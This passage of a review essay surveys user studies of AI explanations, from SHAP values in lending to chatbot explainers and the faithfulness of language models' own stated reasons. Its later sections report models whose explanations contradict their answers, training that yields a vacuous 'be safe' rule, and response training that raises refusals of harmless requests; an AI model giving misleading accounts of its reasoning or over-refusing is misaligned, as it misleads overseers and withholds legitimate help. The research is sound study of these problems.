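Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in a lending task. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website, where a random forest of 100 trees estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The forest used seven facts about the borrower, each with two to four possible values.

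The screen showed a table of 16 loan requests with a SHAP value for each fact in each request. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 percent, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction. They had to work out the general pattern themselves from these local explanations.

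Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator. Another 107, all with degrees or similar qualifications, took part online alone. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of each value and how the features interact.

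| Stage | Average rating, moderated | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants chose which of five ranges a new borrower's predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Their wrong answers were often close. On average they missed by 1.07 and 1.22 ranges, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

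Answering the questions did not lower people's confidence in their understanding, which fell sharply only when they saw how many they had got wrong. By the end, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. Writing an explanation also lowered confidence in the moderated group, who spent 11 minutes on it, but made little difference in the online group, who spent 7. A refused applicant gets no test results, so she may never discover that she has misunderstood the model.

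One likely cause is that SHAP gives each feature a single number that includes its interactions with other features, so the same amount of debt can have different values for two applicants. A reader who has seen only one applicant's value will probably expect it to apply to the other.

Most of this overconfidence, though, came before the explanations. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the SHAP values raised that rating by just 0.42. Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without explanations, so the test scores don't show how much people learned from the SHAP values. They also didn't show any group a global explanation, such as a surrogate tree, which might leave people just as overconfident.

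### Noticing what a system cannot do

A good explanation should also help people notice a fault. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. The researchers secretly gave the systems some of the pictures in black and white, and chose cases where this made the answer wrong. The 160 participants saw the pictures in colour, along with the systems' answers, and rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. Only half of them also saw the explanations.

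The explanations often mentioned colours, when they should have revealed that the systems could not see colour. Asked for the season in a black-and-white picture, one system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could have guessed that the trees were green without seeing their colour.

Explanations led people to give the systems higher ratings for recognising colours, even though the systems could not do so in these cases. The average rating was 1.7–1.8 without explanations and 1.9–2.4 with them, depending on the system and the data set. Ratings of overall competence also rose, from 1.6–1.9 to 1.9–2.2, though people still thought the systems were poor.

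Explanations did not consistently help people locate the fault. For one system on computer-generated scenes, the gap between the ratings people gave it for shapes and for colours grew from 0.4 to 1.0 when they saw explanations. For the same type of system on photographs, the gap shrank from 0.5 to 0.3.

These local explanations were unfaithful, since they cited evidence the system did not have, and that may have been a bigger problem than their scope. Sieker and colleagues also showed each participant a mix of systems and both kinds of picture, so no participant could study one faulty system at length. They did not test a global explanation, and one produced in the same way might have been just as misleading.

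### Satisfaction, speed and trust

In the heart-disease study, readers made more errors on the test with global explanations than with local ones, but did not rate the global ones lower. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, their average agreement that an explanation showed how the model would behave for another patient was 0.71 and 0.67 for the two local explanations, and 0.72 and 0.74 for the two global ones. Readers did find the global explanations wordier, rating them 0.56 and 0.52 for wordiness, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for the local ones.

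Some participants had strong preferences that were not visible in the averages. A clustering algorithm divided the 49 participants into three groups: 11 who strongly preferred local explanations, 16 who strongly preferred global ones but criticised the writing, and 22 who mildly preferred global ones. All three groups made more errors with global explanations. Sivaprasad and colleagues found no demographic pattern behind the mild preference for global explanations and suggest that people may differ in cognitive style. The algorithm derived the groups from these participants' answers, so another sample might divide differently.

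Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, also found that people liked global explanations. They asked 42 people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation of a trained classifier. The explanations came from four methods. LIME listed important words for a single review, and a logistic regression listed them for the classifier as a whole. A global decision tree gave rules for the whole classifier, and Anchors gave a short rule that is nearly sufficient for one review's result and also applies to other reviews that meet its conditions.

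| Method | Scope and format | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global, words | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | global, rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | narrow group of cases, rules | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | local, words | 2.55 | 2 |

People found global explanations more satisfying in both formats, so the format alone doesn't account for the difference. The effect on trust is less clear, because the two global methods differed greatly. Each person rated the explanations for only one review and chose the most trustworthy explanation for one other.

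The participants' comments suggest that they judged the explanations by how plausible they seemed. They trusted words that seemed to belong in a film review, and global methods tend to select such words because they appear in many reviews. Satisfaction did not depend much on faithfulness. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logistic regression agreed with the classifier 99 percent of the time and the tree only 76 percent, but participants found the two almost equally satisfying.

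The 99 percent was also easy for a global explanation to reach, because the classifier was itself linear and another linear model could match it almost perfectly.

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that local explanations are more practical, based on how long people took to classify a review. That time fell most clearly with Anchors and changed less consistently with LIME. But participants were asked to judge the review, not to predict the classifier's output. A hint can make people faster because it helps them understand or because they follow it without thinking, and response times don't distinguish the two. Anchors' rules also saved more time than LIME's word lists, so the benefit came partly from the format.

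### Adding a written commentary

Some of the difficulty may come from the charts used to present explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, each from a different scenario, with and without a commentary written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Four charts explained single predictions, such as one patient's risk of death, and three explained whole models, such as one that predicts bicycle rentals. After each chart, people rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction on a scale from 1 to 5.

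| | Gain in felt understanding | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local charts | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Global charts | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| All charts | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The differences between local and global charts were far from significant, with p-values of 0.80 and 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that commentary makes people feel they understand both kinds of chart better. Felt understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and the gains were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check.

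The comparison concerns how much the commentary added, and two charts can gain the same amount from very different starting points, so the result is not evidence that people understand local and global explanations equally well. Truss and colleagues also point out that they did not test for equivalence, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

No participant saw both a local and a global explanation of the same model, so scope was also tied to the scenario. Averaged over both conditions, felt understanding was 3.9 for the local charts and 3.7 for the global ones. But the local charts ranged from 3.6 (a heatmap of a faulty circuit board) to 4.3 (highlighted words in a biography), so the topic or the type of chart could easily produce a gap of 0.2.

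Participants weren't asked what the charts meant, so the commentary could have raised the ratings without improving comprehension. The researchers had told the language model to mention any relevant gains in accuracy, so its commentary on the circuit board heatmap said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. That improvement is a reason to trust the system, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap. The circuit board heatmap had the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53.

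The increase in trust closely followed the increase in people's sense that they understood. Truss and colleagues accept that people may have really understood more, or that a logical-sounding text may have only made them think they did.

### Why the results conflict

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, try to explain why user studies have found different effects from adding a global explanation to local ones. In some studies, the global explanation helped people understand the model and stopped them from trusting it too much. In others, it increased their workload without improving their performance.

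How much people learn from an explanation may depend on the type of data the model uses. If the model uses a table of figures, a reader can't see how variables such as debt and income produce a score, so an explanation of what each variable does tells her something new. If the model uses text or images, she can often check the result herself. For example, when a tool highlights a mistake in an essay, a teacher can check it by reading the sentence.

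The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey cites only two studies on each side, and its own overview table lists one of the two unfavourable studies as using numerical and categorical data, where the idea would predict text or images.

The experiments above only partly fit the idea. The zebra-picture experiment fits, since the global explanation did not help there. The heart-disease study is a closer test because its global explanation also showed which rule applied to the patient, so in effect it added a global explanation to a local one, for a model that used tabular data. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, this should have helped, but people made more errors, partly because of the scoring.

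Even with text and images, a reader can check only what the system shows her. The teacher can confirm that a highlighted mistake is real, but she would have to reread the whole essay to find the ones the tool missed. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore recommend a global explanation for such tasks too, to tell people what the system is likely to overlook. An experiment that tests only how well people judge single results would not measure this benefit.

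The experiments also compared different things, which may account for much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | No explanation | Local only | Global only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra pictures | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Heart disease | no | yes | no | yes |
| Loan requests | for self-ratings only | yes | no | no |
| Film reviews | for response times only | yes | yes | no |

To separate the effects of local and global explanations, an experiment needs to test four conditions on the same model and in the same format: no explanation, local only, global only, and both. Researchers can infer little about how much a global explanation adds to local ones from how much local explanations add to a global one, as with the zebra pictures.

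### The readers and the models tested

Most participants had no stake in the result. Of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, only 12 tested the experts the system was meant for. Many of the others used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. In the lending experiment, the online group explored the SHAP values for an average of 3.8 minutes and the moderated group for 9.8 minutes. A real applicant who was refused a loan might study the refusal letter for much longer, or give up sooner.

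Expertise may also change which explanation people want. Ziadeh and Knoche report that specialists such as doctors care more about how the model works overall and rely less on local explanations, because they can judge a case from the raw data. The heart-disease study could not test this. About 82 percent of its participants were aged 18 to 30, while all the trees described patients aged 60 or over.

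The models were also small, with seven features in the lending model and between 6 and 10 endpoints in the heart-disease trees. Small models probably favour global explanations, because a complete account can still be short. For a lending model with dozens of features, a global account would have to be longer or less faithful. Short sessions probably favour local explanations, because a general rule takes time to learn and becomes worthwhile only after many cases, while a local explanation is useful immediately.

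These experiments also barely test the main objection to a single global explanation, that it may be wrong for some cases. The heart-disease rules were exact, and the logistic regression for film reviews was nearly exact. Only Bo and colleagues' global formula for house prices was clearly wrong for some cases, namely large houses. To find out whether applicants would notice such a fault, a lender could give them a global explanation that is wrong for new accounts, then ask them to predict decisions for both new and established accounts.

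## Whether questioning an explanation corrects misreadings

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed explanation and no chance to ask about it. If the case for dialogue is right, people should do better when they can ask questions, because the answers would correct their wrong assumptions. They would then gradually build a sound understanding of the model from many local explanations.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations. People found these explanations more useful and performed better together with the AI system, but they took longer. The studies had conflicting results on mental effort and overconfidence, and the review lists learning among the outcomes that needed more research. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, likewise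 note that researchers often ask whether users are satisfied but seldom test what they have understood.

### How nine people misread three explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, directly studied misreadings. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. In the scenario, a neural network scored requests for a higher credit limit using six facts about each customer. Customers needed 50 points out of 100, and an applicant called Alex scored 31.

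Participants saw three local explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. A SHAP chart showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would get him approved. Response curves, technically called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, showed how his score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

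For each explanation, the interviewer asked which facts had mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, whether increasing a fact's value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they often inferred one from a guess about how the explanation worked.

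| Explanation | What it can answer | A common unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Which facts mattered most, and whether each helped or hurt | A fact's contribution shows which way to change it | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | What to change | The facts that need to change mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Response curves | Whether an increase would help, and what to change | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the fact mattered | 9 of 9 |

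All nine also assumed that Alex's response curves applied to other applicants.

These conclusions can be badly wrong. One participant reasoned that because three facts had counted against Alex, their values must be too low. In the earlier account example, a customer with a new account and above-average activity of 0.5 has a score of −0.5. SHAP attributes −0.05 of it to her activity and −0.45 to the new account. By the participant's reasoning, she should increase her activity. But more activity lowers a new account's score, so raising hers to 0.7 would reduce her score to −0.7.

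The interviewer then showed all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained the answers to all four questions, but this did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One had ranked the facts by their response curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves did show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

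Finally, participants questioned a chatbot that found the right explanation for each question. It made information easier to find, but many misreadings remained. One participant studying Alex's SHAP chart saw a ranking for the whole model and called the difference between the two rankings "very confusing". The chatbot had not explained that both could be correct, because one describes Alex and the other averages over many applicants. Another participant read the SHAP chart and still believed that the facts in the counterfactual were the important ones.

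Nine interviews can show that misreadings persist, but not how often. The participants had defended their readings twice before using the chatbot, which may have made them harder to persuade.

### Adding the limits to the answer

Xuan and colleagues drew on research showing that readers are more likely to give up a misconception if a text identifies the mistake and explains why it is wrong, as well as giving the right answer. They built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that does this for misreadings of explanations.

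The Navigator first identifies what the user wants to know. It then checks notes on the displayed explanation's purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it cannot support. If the explanation can answer the question, the Navigator uses it. Otherwise, it tells the user why not and shows one that can. For example, a user looking at response curves might ask which fact mattered most. The Navigator would reply that the curves cannot rank the facts, because each curve varies one fact and holds the rest fixed, and would then show the SHAP chart. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary code calculates the explanations.

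The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or response curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a restricted chatbot that disclosed the explanation's limits but did not offer a different explanation. The third used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

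Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Explanation alone | Limits disclosed | Limits disclosed and another explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
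| SHAP chart, answerable | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP chart, not answerable | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Response curves, not answerable | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

The full Navigator group scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the group with the explanation alone on answerable questions about response curves. The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly on answerable questions for either type of explanation.

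People who had only the chart did about as well on the unanswerable SHAP questions as random guessing, which would have got about 28 percent right. Disclosing the explanation's limits helped, and adding another explanation helped further, perhaps because the contrast made it clearer what the original was for. Even so, people who used the full Navigator got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

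### What the test can and cannot show

People who have just heard a lot about an explanation's limits might choose "cannot tell" more readily, whatever the question. Anyone who always chose it would get all the unanswerable questions right and all the answerable ones wrong. The chatbot groups improved on both kinds, so a general tendency to choose "cannot tell" cannot explain the whole gain.

A more serious concern is that part of the chatbots' advantage may come from the instructions. Before the chat, both chatbot groups read that their goal was to find out what they could and could not learn from the explanation. They also saw sample questions, including whether the SHAP chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants. The test later included a question about whether a particular factor was the most important for all applicants. People with only the explanation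 did not see this page, though they did know they would be tested on whether the explanation gave enough information. The instructions do not explain the difference between the two chatbots, because both groups saw the same page.

The experiment also had no group whose chatbot supplied another explanation without disclosing any limits. Xuan and colleagues left it out because that kind of chatbot had not reliably helped in the interviews. The experiment therefore shows what a second explanation adds to disclosure, but not whether a second explanation would work as well without disclosure. The evidence that both are necessary still rests partly on nine interviewees.

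Most importantly, the test measures whether people understand the explanation, not the model. Someone could correctly answer "cannot tell" to all six unanswerable questions and still be unable to predict anyone's score. A participant who said that more punctual payments would raise Alex's score may well have been right about the model, but the answer counted as wrong if the SHAP chart did not establish it.

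The Navigator therefore mainly stops people from combining local explanations incorrectly. An applicant who knows that her letter describes only her own case will not wrongly apply it to her brother, but she still will not know how the lender treats him. People who received only the limits seemed to notice this gap, as they rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than did people who had seen it without a chatbot. Those who also received another explanation did not rate it as less detailed than that group did.

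### Finding an answer during the conversation

Other studies test whether people can find information while using the tool. The best-known example is *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022). It compared TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about a model, with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient.

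| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Healthcare workers answered 79 percent of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 percent with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. Much of the difference came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. On the dashboard, people had to open the right tab, select the case and rank the features themselves.

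This is good evidence that a chat makes answers easier to find. But participants could look up every answer, so the study doesn't show what they would have known without the tool. Every question also had an answer in both systems, so nobody had to recognise the limits of an explanation. Separately, 73 percent of healthcare workers and 54 percent of the machine-learning group said they would be more likely to use the chat than the dashboard in future.

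TalkToModel also shows how a system can improve each answer while making the answers less coherent with one another. For each case, it tries LIME with four neighbourhood widths and a version of SHAP, and normally reports the explanation that does best on a faithfulness test. Two applicants who compare their answers may therefore be comparing rankings from different methods.

Newer language models make such conversations easier. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the part of TalkToModel that handles the conversation and leaves the explanations unchanged. In a study with 30 people, which again tested how well they could find answers, users of the new version completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns than users of the original.

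A chat can also help people avoid mixing up local and global explanations. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, asked people with healthcare backgrounds which feature had contributed most to one patient's predicted risk of heart disease. With a dashboard that showed both local and global feature rankings, all five participants instead named the top feature for the model as a whole. With a chatbot and a different patient, four of the five named the right local feature. The chatbot avoided the confusion by giving only the local ranking, so the participants may not have learned how the two differ. One of them also thought the chatbot's language model was making the medical predictions. The researchers had excluded five of their ten recruits over suspect answers, so these results are only suggestive.

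Many people want dialogue with explanation tools, but that is weak evidence that dialogue improves their understanding. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who used explanation tools, 24 of whom asked for some form of interactive dialogue. The same number disliked not knowing how accurate the explanations were, a problem that a chat solves only if it reports their accuracy.

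### What people know after the help has gone

A stricter test removes the help before asking participants about the model. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with 42 people, using a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model was additive, so one curve per feature gave a complete global explanation. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which produced implausible patterns, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds.

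Participants studied 16 cases with the curves in front of them and learned how far off the model's predictions and their own had been. The model predicted half of the cases badly. Some participants could question a chatbot, while others could read a fixed list of questions and answers on the same topics. Without the chatbot or the list, participants then predicted rentals for new cases and took a test.

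On average, people's predictions were off by 99 rentals and the model's by 121, so they had learned to correct some of its mistakes. They correctly answered 48 percent of the questions about how the model worked, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also identified 33 percent of the regions where it performed badly, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The chatbot group did not differ from the group with the fixed list on any of these measures. The experiment had only 42 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference, and it had no group without help. Still, its results do not support the idea that conversation itself produces better understanding.

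*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reports a more favourable result. Conversations about fixed explanations significantly improved people's comprehension, both objectively measured and self-rated, while reading the explanations alone did not. The two findings may be compatible, because Kruschel's comparison group had a list of answers to common questions. The benefit may come from getting those questions answered, whether in a chat or from a list.

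Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* tested SHAPRap, an interface that combines local and global explanations of a lending model and lets users interact with them without conversation. It shows a table of loan requests with coloured SHAP values and, beside it, a chart of how much each value of a feature usually contributes. An orange warning marks any contribution far outside the usual range, to discourage users from generalising from it. Users can sort the table and point to any item for an explanation in words.

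Sixteen people explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes, rated their understanding, and then predicted the model's output for six new requests with the global charts still visible. Eleven believed they knew at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven did better than random guessing. The test was relatively easy because Chromik had chosen requests with few unusual contributions. The overconfidence resembles what Chromik and colleagues found with SHAP values alone. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the warnings or the global charts reduced it.

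### Questions about a large global explanation

Dialogue can also start with a global explanation that is too long to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) presents a system for exploring such explanations of an image classifier, which can contain thousands of rules. The system stores the local explanations behind the rules in a database. A language model turns each question into a database query, and the system answers in words with supporting pictures. For example, when asked which objects appear with sculptures in the explanations for living rooms, it found that walls did in 80 percent of cases and sofas in 60 percent.

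This approach could reduce the conflict between length and faithfulness, because the reader sees only the part of the explanation she asks about. It should also improve coherence, since every answer comes from the same database. But translating questions into queries can introduce new contradictions. When Vasu and Mangannavar reworded questions without changing their meaning, 5.9 percent of the new versions gave a different result.

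The system returned the right result for 95 percent of questions that followed the patterns in its training data, but for only 35 percent of a set with unfamiliar wording or requirements. For informally worded questions, the figure was 12 percent. Over 99 percent of the queries in the unfamiliar set ran without an error, so in nearly two thirds of these cases the user would have received a wrong answer with no error message. Vasu and Mangannavar tested only the queries, not people, so their results don't show whether users understand the classifier better or prefer the system.

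### What a corrective conversation needs and what it costs

These studies suggest that a reply has to address the conclusion a person has already drawn as well as her next question. If the applicant whose Shapley value for debt was −25 asks whether paying off her debt would raise her score by 25, the lender should first tell her that the Shapley value does not answer that question, and then that the model's score for her would be 30 points higher without the debt.

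A smooth conversation may make misreadings worse if it never checks whether the stated reasons affected the model's output. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a travel assistant that justifies its recommendation by citing preferences the traveller mentioned earlier. The explanation fits the conversation well, but the traveller cannot tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation. Mathur and Desai warn that this can create an unwarranted sense of coherence, though they argue this from the example and did not test it.

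The main drawback for users is the extra time. In the Navigator experiment, people with only the explanation finished in 10.1 minutes on average, while the full Navigator group took 16.2 minutes. That group spent about seven of those minutes in the chat, where they asked around 12 questions. TalkToModel halved the time needed to find an answer, but to learn what an explanation cannot show, people have to ask questions they might not otherwise ask. The Navigator's users had to ask a minimum number of questions, whereas asking was optional in the bicycle study, and people there made only modest use of the help.

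A lender that used such a system would also need someone to write accurate notes on the limits of every type of explanation, and the system would still make mistakes. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the Navigator's responses and found that it had chosen a suitable tool for 83. In tests of SimXAI, 6 to 9 percent of replies were not fully supported by the explanation they were supposed to report. The lender would need to keep the original explanation on the screen, as the Navigator does, so that applicants could check the replies against it.

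A fixed warning might achieve some of the same benefit more simply, because many people make the same mistakes. Under a SHAP chart, the lender could print: "This chart shows what affected your score, but not which way to change each factor." The warning would have to name the likely mistake, because people in the Navigator experiment did badly when they had only a brief note describing what the explanation showed. None of these studies compared such a warning with a chatbot.

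An applicant cannot learn how the lender treats people in general from a warning or a chat about a single file. If she asks about that, the lender has to give her a global or regional account and say how often that account is wrong.

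## Whether language models face the same choice

The models discussed so far turn a list of facts into a score, and a separate tool explains them. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text, so anyone can ask it for its reasons. A lender that used one to assess applications could print the reply in its letters at almost no cost. Researchers can also trace the internal computation behind one answer or label parts of the model that are active in many answers.

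Language models face the same choice between local and global accounts. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It distinguishes between explanations of why two nearly identical inputs get different outputs and descriptions of what many cases have in common.

### Predicting a model's answers from its reasons

The usual test of a model's stated reasons is counterfactual simulatability. The idea is older, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to free-form explanations in words. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers how the model will answer related questions. The researchers then ask the model those questions to check the reader's inferences.

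In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for pork belly too, but it answered "no". Dix and colleagues call this inconsistency of decisions.

Let C be the set of related questions to which an explanation implies an answer. Chen and colleagues measure two things:

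precision = share of questions in C that the model answers as the explanation implies

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

Precision is a kind of faithfulness, and generality corresponds roughly to coverage. "All birds can fly" implies answers about eagles, penguins and ostriches, so it is more general than "eagles can fly".

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

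Precision and generality were also unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The trade-off between faithfulness and coverage would suggest a negative correlation, but it applies to surrogates fitted to a model's outputs. Nobody had fitted GPT-4's explanations to its other answers, so even a narrow reason could be wrong. At this stage the problem only resembles the lender's, although the correlations compare different explanations and do not show what would happen if someone broadened one of them.

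A precision of 80 percent can also flatter an explanation, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two facts, such as two patients or two employees. Other language models predicted the tested models' answers, and the gain was the share of prediction error that the explanations removed. Raising accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. Random variation in the answers explains only part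 of the shortfall from 100 percent. For one model with a gain of 36 percent, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 78 percent.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

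People may benefit less than these figures suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models doing a similar task gained 15 to 32 percentage points. Explanations helped people most when the criterion they stated also determined the answer to the follow-up question. Some participants changed a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

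The type of explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions, percentage points |
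|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word or words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Pointing to one sentence was several times as useful as giving reasons written after the answer, which are the closest to what a refused applicant would get. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the task, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's first study found a clear advantage.

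All these tests use short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer text, where a reader can infer only part of the output. A reader given the explanation "the summary should include the key event" can predict that a summary of an article on the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will describe it.

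### Training explanations and answers to agree

A developer can remove contradictions by changing the explanations or by changing the answers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked the model how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it requests from that category. A panel of language-model judges scored whether each response followed the rule the model had stated, and training rewarded agreement between the two. These explanations are regional because each rule covers one category.

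The table shows how often the model refused new requests that its rule implied it would refuse, and the normalised simulatability gain on a separate set of borderline requests.

| What training changed | Expected refusals that occurred | Simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −0.09 |
| The explanations | 92% | 0.81 |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 |
| The responses | 62% | −0.29 |

Changing the explanations made the model far more predictable. Changing the responses cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1 to 10 percent. This second method resembles Dix and colleagues' proposal to retrain a lender's model to be consistent with its past explanations, and both are limited by the quality of the rule.

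Without safeguards, the training often produced models whose rule for every situation was "be safe". That rule is consistent and may be accurate under the model's own interpretation of safety, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. Zhou and colleagues' measure of sharpness penalises vague rules for the same reason. Pres and colleagues discouraged vagueness by requiring each explanation to state what the model would and would not write, and by choosing judges with opposing ethical views, who tend to disagree about what a vague rule permits. The lender's conflict does reappear here, because once training fits the explanations to the responses, a short rule for every situation can stay faithful by conveying very little.

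Consistency also depends on which cases the training covers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted cues in questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They rewarded reasoning that allowed another model to predict the answer without the cue. A score combining correct detections and false alarms rose by about 35 points. When they trained on ordinary related questions instead, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question. Training on cues that favour an answer raised the score on cues that argue against one only from 53 to 57.

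In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained broader results by training on behaviour found in real conversations. Their system looks for unexpected responses, edits the prompt and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

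They trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new conversations, prompts from a different source and planted cues, roughly matching those of a much stronger outside model. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On new cases, those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

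### Whether the reasons describe the computation

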